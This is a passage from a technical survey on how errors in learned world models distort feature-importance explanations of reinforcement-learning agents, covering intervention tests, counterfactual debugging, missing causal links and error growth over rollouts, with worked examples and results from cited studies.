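Suppose that raising a greenhouse's heater by one setting warms the air by 2°C. A fan has no effect on the temperature, but in all the recorded data it runs at the same setting as the heater. A model that attributes the warming to the fan will predict every held-out temperature correctly. If someone then turns up the heater alone by one setting, the greenhouse warms by 2°C, but the model predicts no change. An importance value computed through the model's link from fan to temperature will credit the fan with the heater's effect.

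An intervention-response test can find this error. It runs the environment twice from the same state, once with a change and once without, and then does the same in the model. If $\Delta$ is the real difference between the two runs and $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted difference, the relative response error is

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta - \Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

A score of 0 means the model predicts the response to the change exactly. Predicting no response scores 1, so a score above 1 means the model's prediction is worse than assuming the change has no effect. A constant error cancels out because it is the same in both of the model's runs.

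*Do-JEPA* (2026) uses the same random noise in both runs, so only the intervention can make them differ. It also identifies the variables that should not respond. The relative error is undefined for these variables, so the test has to use the size of the false response, such as the 2°C of warming that the greenhouse model predicts when only the fan speeds up. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) restores a simulator to the same point in each of 100 trajectories, changes one control command, and compares the real and modelled effects on each state variable over time. The changes stay within the range of the training data. Larger changes would also test how well the model extrapolates.

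A test of the model should change the input by the same amount as the importance formula does. Suppose a model's prediction is off by $0.01\sin(100s)$. The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, and the predicted effect of changing $s$ by 1 is wrong by at most 0.02. But the slope is wrong by up to 1, so a gradient-based importance value could be badly wrong while one based on a larger change is nearly right.

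*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains how ordinary prediction error can miss a bad response. It compares $K$ possible actions from the same state and splits the mean squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert e_k\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar e\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert e_k - \bar e\rVert^2$$

Here $e_k$ is the prediction error for action $k$ and $\bar e$ is the average over the actions. The first part is common to all the actions, and the second is the error in the response. If two actions have errors of 3 and 5, for example, the total is 17, of which 16 is common and 1 is response error. If retraining changes the errors to −2 and 2, the total falls to 4 but the response error rises from 1 to 4.

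The results for LeWM were similar. The common part initially made up 62–89% of LeWM's error. A controlled change on PushT, a pushing task, lowered the total error over long horizons but raised the normalised response error.

In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) measured world models' responses to actions on two robot tasks. They changed the first action of a rollout, kept the later ones the same, and gave more weight to changes with larger real effects. They retrained TD-MPC2's dynamics model on 100,000 interactions from different sources, including expert demonstrations and similar demonstrations with noise added to the actions. The table compares the models trained on these two kinds of demonstrations for an action change of size 0.2.

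| Task and horizon | State error, demonstrations | State error, noisy demonstrations | Response error, demonstrations | Response error, noisy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg, 1 step | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Inserting a peg, 5 steps | 0.154 | 0.120 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Pushing a cube, 10 steps | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.97 | 1.31 |

After one step of the peg task, the two versions had the same state error but different response errors. After 10 steps of pushing, the version with the smaller state error had the larger response error. Part of the response error comes from converting latent states into positions. On the pushing task, even perfectly predicted latent states would have produced a response error of 0.37 after 10 steps.

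Gaggar and colleagues focus on actions because a deployed robot can change only its actions. Their test is most relevant to outcome values, since withholding a feature makes the agent act differently. Counterfactual importance and the saliency of a predicted return depend on what happens when a state feature changes, so a test for them should alter the features themselves. Either test needs an environment that can return to exactly the same state, which usually means a simulator. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that most benchmarks do not explicitly test whether predictions change appropriately with actions, and the need for such an environment may be one reason.

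### Nudging a pendulum

The earlier study *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* shifted the hidden states of two models of Atari games and found correlated changes in their predictions. This is evidence that the models use those representations, but the changes could still have the wrong size or direction. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the response to a shift with the correct answer from a simulator.

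They trained 35 TD-MPC2 models on a simulated pendulum, with seven training configurations and five seeds for each. The pendulum's angular acceleration is

$$\ddot\theta = -\omega^2\sin\theta - \gamma\dot\theta + \kappa u$$

where the terms describe gravity, damping and the motor. They first checked whether the models' rollouts followed the real motion, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is predicting no motion. After 10 steps the baseline configuration scored 0.58. A "memoriser" that looked up the most similar recorded state scored 0.28. Six of the seven configurations beat the memoriser by a statistically significant margin at 10 steps, but only two did so at 5. At 25 steps none was significantly better than predicting no motion.

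For the nudge test, they altered part of each latent state before the rollout. The altered part covered the directions in which the latent state responds most to the pendulum's real state. They then measured the relative response error:

| Configuration | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.09 |
| No data augmentation (lowest errors) | 0.84 | 1.29 | 1.73 |
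| Range over all seven | 0.84–1.05 | 1.29–1.61 | 1.73–2.27 |

At 5 steps, the baseline was no better than predicting that the nudge would have no effect. At 10 and 25 steps, every configuration was worse than predicting no effect. The models trained without data augmentation had the lowest response errors throughout, but at 10 steps their rollouts had the second-lowest score for following the real motion. Francisco and colleagues report no uncertainty for the response errors, so the ranking of configurations may not be reliable.

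The results do not translate directly into errors in importance values, because predictions with the same relative error can affect importance differently. If the real response is 2, predictions of 5 and −1 both have a relative error of 1.5. The first makes the feature look too important, while the second makes it look less important than it is and reverses the direction of its effect. If a model exaggerated the response to every feature by the same factor, the values would be wrong but their ranking would be right. The direction and size of each response are therefore worth recording separately.

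There are several reasons not to read too much into the pendulum figures:

- Francisco and colleagues used a linear map to convert latent states into observations. If the model stored the dynamics in a nonlinear form, the map could make a good prediction look bad.
- They altered only the selected directions of the latent state, and relevant information may lie elsewhere.
- The test states had higher angular velocities than random actions normally produce and were far from the training data. Errors on ordinary states could be much smaller.
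- TD-MPC2 does not learn to reconstruct its observations. They did not test models that do, such as DreamerV3.

Someone testing a model before computing importance values could avoid some of these problems by changing the simulator's state instead of the latent state. The encoder would then process the resulting observation as usual, and the tester could choose the states that need explaining.

### Separating model, value and reward errors

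After an agent fails, comparing its predictions with what happened can help find the cause. In *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*, Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025) do this for agents that train inside a world model, as Dreamer does. At each step, they compare the predicted states, actions, values and rewards with the observed trajectory to tell whether the failure comes from the world model, the value estimate or the reward prediction. For instance, if the predicted states are right but an expected reward never arrives, the reward prediction is probably wrong. They demonstrated the method on several goal-oriented tasks.

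The same separation is useful for importance values, because a predicted return can depend on all three. If the value function responds wrongly to a feature, collecting more data to improve the predicted states will not correct that feature's importance.

However, a trajectory usually contains many differences between prediction and observation, and most of them may be harmless. Comparing predictions with observations does not show which differences changed the result.

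### Counterfactual debugging

Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, identify the time steps that cause a policy to earn a different return in the real environment than in its model. Their method needs the policy, one recorded real trajectory, and a model that can start from any state in that trajectory. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of time steps and replay the trajectory from the beginning. At steps outside the set, use the recorded transition. At steps inside it, let the policy act and the model supply the reward and next state.
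2. Whenever the replay is off the recorded path, let the model supply the transition whether or not the step is in the set. The method therefore never has to run the real environment again.
3. Subtract the return of this mixed rollout from the real return. With no steps in the set the difference is zero, and with all of them it is the whole gap.
4. Repeat with other sets and calculate a Shapley value for each time step, just as for features. The values add up to the gap.

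Because the model generates the rest of the rollout after a departure from the path, Shapley values can assign part of a later error's effect to an earlier one. Suppose the model's return is 10 and the real return is 4, and an early error accounts for 4 points of the gap and a later one for 2. Switching only the later step to the model gives a return of 6. Switching only the early step gives 10, because the model then generates the later step too, which removes the later error. The early step's Shapley value is $\tfrac12[(4-10)+(6-10)] = -5$ and the later step's is $\tfrac12[(4-6)+(10-10)] = -1$. If the later error had remained in place, the values would have been −4 and −2.

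A trajectory of 1,860 steps has $2^{1860}$ possible sets of steps. To make the search feasible, Li and colleagues split the trajectory in half and treat each half as a single player. They discard any block whose credit is close to zero, halve the remaining blocks, and continue until each block is one step long, which takes 11 rounds. The search works if only a few steps matter and their effects within a block don't cancel out.

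Their main example is the video game Pong. An ordinary simulator stood in for the world model, and a version that occasionally blacked out the agent's view stood in for the real environment. The agent scored 21 in the first and 15 in the second. Only 2 of the 15 blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the lower score. The blackout at step 536 did not lead to a lost point until step 600, so someone looking for errors near the lost point could easily have missed it.

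Removing those two blackouts restored the full score. The search used 156 rollouts, whereas the same calculation without halving failed with 5,000. Li and colleagues used their own method's ranking to decide how many blackouts mattered, but replaying the game without those blackouts provided a separate check.

Next they changed CoinRun, a platform game, in two ways. In one version, collecting a coin subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10. In the other, wind sometimes pushed the agent back when it jumped. The method explained the entire gap in both versions. In a windy run of 1,000 steps, only 2 of about 10 gusts mattered. In a small gridworld with up to a million steps, the method found all the planted penalties, whether there were 1, 2 or 5.

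Li and colleagues introduced the differences themselves in all these experiments. They also tested two learned models, where nobody knew the right answer in advance. One was DIAMOND, which generates Pong frames. Over 48 runs, it overestimated the return by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 after 2,000. The other was LeWM, which they tested on a cube-moving task. To check the credit, they replaced the model's predictions with real transitions at the top-ranked steps and counted how many replacements it took to reproduce the real outcome.

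| Ranking of steps | DIAMOND, replacements needed | LeWM, replacements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley credit | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Error in the predicted image | 6.0 | not available |
| Error in the latent state | 7.3 | 6.4 |

The advantage is less certain than in the controlled experiments. For DIAMOND, the method clearly beat latent error ($p = 0.003$) but not image error ($p = 0.15$), and its advantage for LeWM was also unclear ($p = 0.065$). The table also shows only the better of two rankings for each model. The other ranking needed 5.4 replacements for DIAMOND and 7.0 for LeWM, and the LeWM result is worse than ranking by latent error. The method also needs much more computation than prediction error. Analysing 100 steps of DIAMOND took about 4,400 rollouts, while prediction error takes one model call per step.

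Li and colleagues also examined some individual failures in detail. In one, a simulated humanoid robot fell over while getting up, but its model predicted that it would stand. Replacing the four sections with the largest prediction errors, of up to 250 mm, closed only 3% of the gap. The method instead attributed the failure to two earlier sections with errors of 16 and 14 mm, which ranked 25th and 28th out of 94. In a driving example, the model turned a red light green and the car moved 5.85 m instead of 0.10 m. Correcting one section, which had the third-smallest prediction error of nine, kept the car stationary. These cases show that the largest prediction error is not always the one to fix, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show how often small errors cause large failures.

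### From returns to importance values

Counterfactual debugging attributes a gap in return to errors in the model, but it does not do the same for a gap in importance values. An error can affect either one without affecting the other. At the bottom-left square of the gridworld, for example, the model's error changes the importance values but not the return.

It should be possible to adapt the method, although this is an inference and Li and colleagues do not propose it. For feature $j$, the quantity to divide among the time steps would be

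$$f_j(Z) = I_j^{\text{real}} - I_j^{Z}$$

where $I_j^{\text{real}}$ is the feature's importance under the real dynamics, and $I_j^{Z}$ is its importance when the model supplies the steps in $Z$ and the real dynamics supply the rest. The Shapley values would then add up to the difference between the real importance and the model's.

One recorded trajectory would no longer be enough, because measuring importance usually means comparing a rollout with another in which the feature has a different value. The altered rollout leaves the recorded path immediately, and under Li and colleagues' rule the model would then generate every later step, even those meant to use the real dynamics. The adapted method would therefore need a simulator or repeated physical trials to provide real transitions from states that may never have occurred. Both rollouts should use the same random noise.

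Cancellation would also be a more serious problem for importance values. Li and colleagues expect the important errors to push the return in the same direction, because a model's mistakes usually hurt a policy optimised in that model. There is no similar reason to expect errors in importance values to be in the same direction.

For example, suppose a change in a feature is multiplied by 0.5 in the first step and by 2 in the second, so its importance after two steps is 1. A model that multiplies it by 1 each time gives the same importance, although it is wrong about both steps. Using the model for only the first step gives an importance of 2, and using it for only the second gives 0.5. The two steps have Shapley values of size 0.75 with opposite signs, so if both were in the same block, their combined credit would be zero and the search would discard them. For short rollouts, it would be safer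 to skip the halving and try every set of steps. A 12-step rollout has 4,096 sets.

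## How wrong equations and missing causal links change importance values

Counterfactual importance relies on the learned model for every link between features, so it is especially vulnerable to model error. An equation can contain the wrong numbers, or the model can lack a link. A missing link is often worse because it can reverse the sign of an importance value even when the model reproduces the observed state perfectly.

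### The procedure

Wang and colleagues start with a trained policy, recordings of it in use, and a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The arrows run between features at the same time step, from features to the action, and from one time step to the next. Explaining one action then takes five steps:

1. Fit an equation $V_i = f_i(\text{parents of } V_i) + U_i$ for each variable by supervised learning. The parents are the variables with arrows into $V_i$, and $U_i$ is noise.
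2. Recover the noise in the state being explained by subtracting each equation's prediction from the observed value.
3. Raise one feature by $\delta$, ignoring that feature's own equation.
4. Recompute every variable downstream of it, ending with the action, and keep the recovered noise fixed.
5. Divide the size of the change in the action by $\delta$.

In their simulations, they repeat this with $-\delta$ and average the two results. Step 2 makes the value specific to one state. Without it, the calculation would give an average over all possible noise values.

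Their one-step example has three features. With their constants, the equations are

$$A = S_1 - 2S_2^2 + 3S_3 + U_A, \qquad S_2 = 2S_1 + U_2$$

The observed state has $S_1 = 0.50$, $S_2 = 0.86$ and $S_3 = -0.88$. The equation for $S_2$ predicts 1.00, so the recovered noise $U_2$ is $-0.14$. If $S_1$ rises by $\delta$, then $S_2$ becomes $2(0.50 + \delta) - 0.14 = 0.86 + 2\delta$. $S_3$ and $U_A$ stay the same and cancel out, which leaves

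$$\frac{\delta - 2\left[(0.86 + 2\delta)^2 - 0.86^2\right]}{\delta} = -5.88 - 8\delta$$

As $\delta$ approaches 0, the effect of $S_1$ approaches $-5.88$, the sum of a direct effect of $+1$ and an effect of $-6.88$ through $S_2$. Saliency would give only the direct effect. The published formula takes the absolute value, 5.88, but we keep the signs here because some errors change them.

### Wrong equations

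Suppose the model learns a coefficient of 1.8 instead of 2. The effect of $S_1$ at this state is $1 - 4 \times 0.86\,\hat\kappa$, where $\hat\kappa$ is the learned coefficient, so it becomes about $-5.19$. A 10% error in the coefficient thus produces a 12% error in the importance value.

The error would have been larger without step 2. The faulty equation predicts $S_2 = 0.90$, so the recovered noise is $-0.04$, and adding it back returns $S_2$ to its observed value of 0.86. If the model had used the true noise of $-0.14$ instead, $S_2$ would have started at 0.76 and the effect would have been $-4.47$, about twice as far from the true value. Recovering the noise corrects the starting point but not the predicted response to a change, because step 4 still uses the learned coefficient.

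A constant error cancels completely. If the model learns $S_2 = 2S_1 + 0.3$, the recovered noise is $-0.44$ and the effect is exactly $-5.88$. (Setting the noise to zero can look better by luck. With the coefficient of 1.8 it gives $-5.48$, but with the correct coefficient it gives $-7$.)

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, prove a more general version of this for world models that reuse the noise from a recorded transition to predict what a different action would have led to. If a model is wrong only about how often each noise value occurs, its counterfactual predictions are exact for some causal model that fits the environment. Otherwise, the error in the predicted state is at most

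$$(1 + \Lambda)\,\varepsilon + \Lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest prediction error after matching the model's noise to the real noise, and $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ is the error in reproducing the observed next state from the recovered noise. $\Lambda$ limits how much more the noise can matter in one situation than in another. With additive noise and exact recovery, the bound is $2\varepsilon$. Importance values divide the difference by $\delta$, so a small bound can still allow a large error. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, the predicted response of a downstream feature could be off by 2 per unit of change.

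Kim and colleagues also measured the benefit of recovering the noise in the Chrome dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under randomly generated obstacles. They trained one image-generating world model and used it to predict what the screen would have shown if the agent had jumped instead of standing. The pixel error on the obstacles, which the jump should not affect, was 2.34 with recovered noise and 9.57 with fresh noise. They changed actions rather than state features and did not compute importance values, but the comparison shows the benefit of recovering the noise because both predictions used the same learned model.

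Equations can also have the wrong form. In their lunar lander experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted all the equations by linear regression, although two of the features record only whether a leg is touching the ground. A linear equation implies that a slight tilt always changes leg contact slightly, even high above the surface. Their importance values differ from saliency only for the lander's position and angle, and they attribute the difference to the causal path through leg contact. So the causal method's values differ from saliency here only because of equations that probably fit poorly.

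### Missing and reversed links

If the model has no link from $S_1$ to $S_2$, then $S_2$ stays at 0.86 when $S_1$ rises, and the effect of $S_1$ is only the direct $+1$, which is positive instead of negative. The table shows the signed effects at the same state for several versions of the model, as $\delta$ approaches 0.

| Model of $S_1$ and $S_2$ | Effect of $S_1$ | Effect of $S_2$ | Effect of $S_3$ |
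|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −5.88 | −3.44 | 3 |
| Constant error of 0.3 | −5.88 | −3.44 | 3 |
| Coefficient 1.8 instead of 2 | −5.19 | −3.44 | 3 |
| Link missing | +1 | −3.44 | 3 |
| Link reversed | +1 | −3.04 | 3 |

The published formula uses absolute values, so a reader would see $S_1$ fall from 5.88 to 1 and from first place to last, but would not see that its effect had changed direction. The ranking is much less sensitive to the coefficient, which would have to fall below about 1.29 before $S_1$ lost first place.

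Wang and colleagues give the noise terms unit Gaussian distributions. Under those conditions, the reversed link, $S_1 = 0.4S_2 + \text{noise}$, fits data on the two features exactly as well as the true equation does, so the direction of the link cannot be identified from those data. Choosing the wrong direction removes the indirect effect of $S_1$ and adds a false indirect effect of 0.4 to $S_2$, which makes two importance values wrong instead of one.

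Step 2 can also hide missing causal links. If the equation for $S_2$ has no parents and predicts its average of 0, step 2 recovers a noise value of 0.86, and the model reproduces the observed state exactly. The same would happen for any state, however many links the model lacked, so checking that a causal model reproduces the state being explained does not test the model.

Stable importance scores also don't show that the causal links are right. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports that scores from its learned causal model varied 82% less across states than random attribution did, and counts this in the model's favour. But in the one-step example, the true effect of $S_1$ is $1 - 8S_2$, which varies widely between states, while the model with the missing link gives $+1$ every time.

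If a model lacks all the links between features, counterfactual importance equals saliency. Missing even one link can change importance values greatly. In the collision-avoidance task of Wang and colleagues, a car has to stop at the end of a road, and its policy uses only the distance remaining. Their causal graph has a link from the distance travelled to the distance remaining, and both features reach a peak importance of 0.502. Without that link, the importance of the distance travelled would be 0.

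#### An experiment with damaged causal graphs

The best measurements of this damage come from outside reinforcement learning. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) developed a gradient-based importance method that uses a user-supplied causal graph to credit a feature for its effects through other features. They tested it on simulated gene activity, where they knew which genes drove the cells' development. They then removed, reversed or added links among these genes in the graph and scored how well the importance ranking still identified them. With the correct graph, the score was 97.8.

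| Change to the graph | 25% of links | 50% of links | 75% of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the links did more harm than removing half of them, as one would expect if each reversal damages two values. False links did little harm. Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because the fitted weight on a false link shrinks towards zero during training. The same changes among background genes hardly affected the score, which stayed above 96. Because the effect depends on which links are wrong, a graph's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate a particular explanation is.

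No one appears to have published a comparable experiment for a reinforcement learning agent. The gene study supplies a graph and deliberately damages it, whereas an agent's model would have gaps in the parts of the environment the agent rarely visited. Those gaps could well be concentrated in important causal links or in unimportant ones.

*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) proves a related result for root-cause analysis, which looks for the variables that caused a system to malfunction. If the causal graph lacks true links, the analysis still reports every true root cause, but it may also report variables that are not root causes. This happens because a fault that spread along a missing link looks like a separate fault in the variable at the link's far end.

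#### Wang and colleagues on imperfect models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect causal model "will cause the counterfactual reasoning result to be biased", which in turn affects the importance values, but they do not measure the bias. As a possible remedy for future work, they propose reporting a confidence level with each value, which would require separating epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the environment.

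A confidence level would help with wrong coefficients. It would help less with missing links if it came from refitting the same causal graph, because every refitted model would lack the same link. In the one-step example, they would all give $+1$.

### Learning the links from data

Yu and colleagues learn the causal graph instead of assuming one. Their inputs are the current state features and the action, and their outputs are mainly the features of the next state. For each input and output, they test whether the output still depends on the input when all the other inputs are held fixed, and draw a link if it does. Holding the others fixed is important because the policy makes actions depend on the state, and a shared history makes features rise and fall together. Plain correlations would produce many false links. (The threshold for accepting a link is adjustable, at some cost in accuracy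 if the graph becomes too sparse.)

A neural network predicts each output from the inputs linked to it and gives each input a weight that depends on the action. To explain an action, the method simulates several steps ahead, discards links with low weights, and traces the remaining paths from the current state to the reward. The explanation is a causal chain, such as supply depots leading to barracks and barracks to marines, rather than an importance value for each feature.

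The tests provably find the correct links under certain assumptions, including that next-state features do not affect one another within a time step. So this kind of graph would not include the link from $S_1$ to $S_2$ that the one-step example needs. Using it to compute importance within a single time step would just give saliency.

To test the method, Yu and colleagues built an environment with five state variables, four possible actions and many misleading correlations. Two of the variables, for example, both tend to rise at every step although neither affects the other. They scored how accurately each approach recovered which variables depend on which under each action:

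| Approach | Dependencies recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| Causal graph plus attention weights | 99.3% |
| Separate causal discovery for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention weights alone, with every link allowed | 90.0% |

The separate approach has to split the data four ways, so each graph is learned from fewer samples. Attention alone did worst, and a score of 90% may be less impressive than it sounds. If the score counts every possible link between state variables under every action, only 26 of the 100 possible links are real, so a model with no links would score 74%.

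Attention alone also produced the false link from game time to supply depots in the StarCraft task. When the agent built depots, time had a weight of about 0.78 in predicting how many there would be. The causal graph has no such link, so the weight there is zero. The error in the links therefore changed an importance-like number, but this is one example and not a controlled measurement.

#### The missing link from workers to money

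The causal graph still lacked the link from workers to money because the agent had explored too little to reveal it. A reader who took the graph to describe StarCraft would conclude that workers do not bring in money. They might then advise the agent to spend less on workers and more on barracks, which would eventually leave it short of money for both. If the model had learned what a worker costs but not what it earns, simulating that advice in the model would seem to confirm it.

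The reader could also wrongly conclude that the agent builds few workers because it learned that they have little benefit, when it never gathered the evidence to learn this. Because the policy trained partly in the same model, the missing link may also explain why training did not favour workers. The problem could then sustain itself. If workers bring no benefit in simulation, the agent has little reason to build more of them and collect the data that would correct the model.

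The researchers noticed the missing causal link because any StarCraft player knows what workers are for. Ordinary accuracy tests would do little to reveal it if the number of workers hardly varies in the data. A similar omission in a model of an unfamiliar chemical plant might go unnoticed.

Adding the link to the graph by hand would only partly solve this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* takes this approach, combining a graph from human experts with equations learned during training. The link would appear in the explanation, but its strength would still have to be estimated from data in which the number of workers barely changes. To measure it, someone would have to make the agent build extra workers and record what happened.

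In the lunar lander environment, Yu and colleagues found no causes for a variable that records whether the lander has come to rest. They say that the policy produced too few opportunities to detect them, but also conclude that resting is not an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion does not follow, because resting earns a reward and happens at most briefly at the end of a landing, so it will be rare in the data however much the agent's training favoured it.

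#### A more recent method

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, replace the independence tests with a model, fitted for each pair of features, that estimates how raising one would change the other with the remaining features held fixed. They draw a link if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. On a simplified strategy game with 14 features, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on independence tests.

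Zhang and colleagues evaluated the graphs by using them to predict the agent's actions. Accuracy on the strategy game was 86.0%, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. This is useful evidence that the graphs capture the agent's behaviour, which is how they say people should read them, but weak evidence that the links are causal, because a feature can predict an action without affecting it. Yet they also use the graphs to predict what would happen if the agent built more of some unit, and that prediction depends on the links being causal. They simulated one such change, and the result agreed with the graph.

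### Hidden common causes and correlated features

A false link between two features does little harm if its fitted strength shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The strength does not shrink to zero if the features share a cause that the model leaves out.

Suppose that $S_1$ has no effect on $S_2$ in the one-step example, and that a hidden variable $H$ drives both:

$$S_1 = H + N_1, \qquad S_2 = 4H + N_2$$

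If $H$ and the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance, a regression of $S_2$ on $S_1$ gives a coefficient of 2. The fitted model is identical to the correct model in the original example, and it gives $S_1$ an effect of $-5.88$. But changing $S_1$ by itself would now not change $S_2$, so the true effect is $+1$. More data of the same kind will only make the estimate of the wrong coefficient more precise. Recovering the noise does not help either, because the error is in how the model predicts $S_2$ will respond to $S_1$.

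The irrigation task could easily have this problem outside a simulation. Wang and colleagues include a noise term in crop growth, which they say can represent unobserved influences such as temperature. In their simulation the noise is independent of everything else, so it doesn't cause the problem. In a real greenhouse, temperature also affects humidity. The fitted effect of humidity on crop weight would then include part of the effect of temperature, and the importance of humidity would be wrong.

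Many quantities in a strategy game change together as the game progresses, so Zhang and colleagues add the time step as a feature to account for this common cause. Otherwise, they assume that their features include all the relevant variables. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which adds causal information to Shapley values, likewise assumes that the noise terms are uncorrelated, but calls this "typically an oversimplification".

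Hidden causes can also make false links more harmful. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$. Two other variables influence $Y$ only through $X$, which helps to separate $X$'s effect from the hidden variable's. With the correct graph, the outermost bounds on the effect of $X$ are 0.01 and 0.41. Adding a false link from one of these two variables directly to $Y$ widens the bounds to −0.23 and 0.59, and a second false link widens them to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider ranges still contain the correct one, but they no longer show that the effect is positive.

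Correlated features can make importance values wrong even when no variable is hidden, as with the greenhouse's heater and fan. In the collision-avoidance task, the distance travelled and the distance remaining always sum to the length of the road. The equation that Wang and colleagues fit for the action could therefore match the data perfectly while using the distance travelled instead of the distance remaining. The distance remaining would then have an importance of 0, although it is the only feature the real policy uses. This error is easy to avoid when the policy is available, because it can be run on altered states instead of fitting a copy.

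Recent work on causal importance in supervised learning mostly acknowledges errors in the graph without measuring their effect. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) states that its methods are sensitive to a wrong graph and warns that errors in the fitted model can carry over into the Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that nobody should read an importance value as a causal effect without a separate, explicit causal model.

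*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal graph from data before computing importance. It reports better results on real datasets, even when the true graph is unknown. On one health dataset, though, its main score was 0.8594, against 0.8589 for a method without a causal graph, and both figures had a margin of more than 0.02. The score measures how well the top-ranked features support prediction, so a method could score well even with many wrong links in its graph.

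### When several causal models fit the same data

Even the right links and exact transition probabilities may not determine a counterfactual. Suppose a machine succeeds half the time in each of two modes, A and B, and has just succeeded in A. If the same random conditions make both modes succeed, it would also have succeeded in B, but if the conditions that make A succeed always make B fail, it would have failed. Both causal models predict a 50% success rate in each mode, so no amount of data on success rates can distinguish them.

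Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of possible counterfactual probabilities for environments with a finite number of states. In one example, an agent moves from state 0 to state 1, and the question is where it would have gone if it had started in state 1 instead. From state 1, it normally moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Across all the causal models that fit, the counterfactual probability of reaching state 2 could be anything from 0 to 1. The popular Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that seeing the agent not reach state 2, when it could have, should not make state 2 more likely in the counterfactual. With that and related assumptions, the probability is exactly 0.6.

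Step 1 of the procedure also assumes that the noise is additive, which allows exactly one noise value for each observation. Wang and colleagues point out that their method can do without this assumption by averaging over all the noise values that fit. The average still depends on the chosen causal model. A world model could therefore pass every test of its predictions and still give the wrong counterfactual importance.

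With limited data, the transition probabilities are uncertain too. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) illustrates this with a learned model of sepsis treatment. According to the best estimate, a different dose at one point would have prevented a bad outcome, but another model supported by the data could imply that the patient would have deteriorated whatever the dose at that point. The paper's method looks for the fewest action changes that would have led to a better outcome under every plausible model. The same reasoning should apply to changes in state features, but the method does not produce importance values for them.

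## How errors grow over simulated steps

Many importance values measure a feature's later effects, such as the effect of today's humidity on irrigation a week from now, or of a robot's speed on all its future rewards. Calculating them requires a rollout, in which each prediction is the input to the next. A small error at each step can make the model badly wrong about a feature's effect ten steps later, and can put the features in the wrong order of importance.

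### How derivatives multiply

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, so that each state determines the next through $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$. By the chain rule, a small change in the first state affects the state $H$ steps later through a product of one-step derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial s_H}{\partial s_0} = J_{H-1} \cdots J_1 J_0$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $s_t$. A learned model can get each factor wrong in two ways. Its derivatives may be wrong, or they may be right but evaluated at a predicted state that the environment never reaches.

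In this invented example, the model's only error is one wrong slope. The output to explain is $x_1 + 1.2\,x_2$, measured $n$ steps in the future. Feature 1 decays to 0.90 of its value at each step, but the model learns 0.95. Feature 2 decays to 0.92 of its value at each step, and the model learns this correctly. The importance of each feature is its weight times $d^n$, where $d$ is its decay factor.

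| Steps ahead | Feature 1, true | Feature 1, model | Feature 2, true and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 1.104 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.774 | 0.791 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.735 | 0.728 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.599 | 0.521 |

After one step, the model overestimates the importance of feature 1 by 6% but still ranks the features correctly. The overestimate grows to 72% after ten steps, and the ranking is wrong from step 6 on.

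The same can happen to a feature's importance for the whole return. If the agent receives a reward of $x_1 + 1.2\,x_2$ at every step, a feature with weight $w$ and decay factor $\lambda$ has an importance of $w/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the model gives 6.90 for feature 1 and 6.98 for feature 2, which is still the right order. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it gives 10.26 and 9.52, although the true value for feature 1 is 6.90. The model's order reverses once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.91, because later steps then count for more.

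Wang and colleagues calculate the importance of past features by chaining copies of their causal model, one for each time step. Every copy uses the same fitted equations, so an error in an equation recurs at each step instead of averaging out. In their blackjack experiment, the player's hand at each earlier step was about equally important to the fourth action, since an extra point gained early remains in the hand. If the fitted equation had carried over only 95% of a change at each step, a change of 1 at the first step would have shrunk to 0.86 by the fourth, and early cards would have seemed less important than they were.

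For past features, recovering the noise keeps the unaltered rollout on the recorded path, so the model's slopes are evaluated at real states. This is an advantage over future returns, where there is no recorded path to follow and the predicted states drift too.

### Stable dynamics, unstable dynamics and contact

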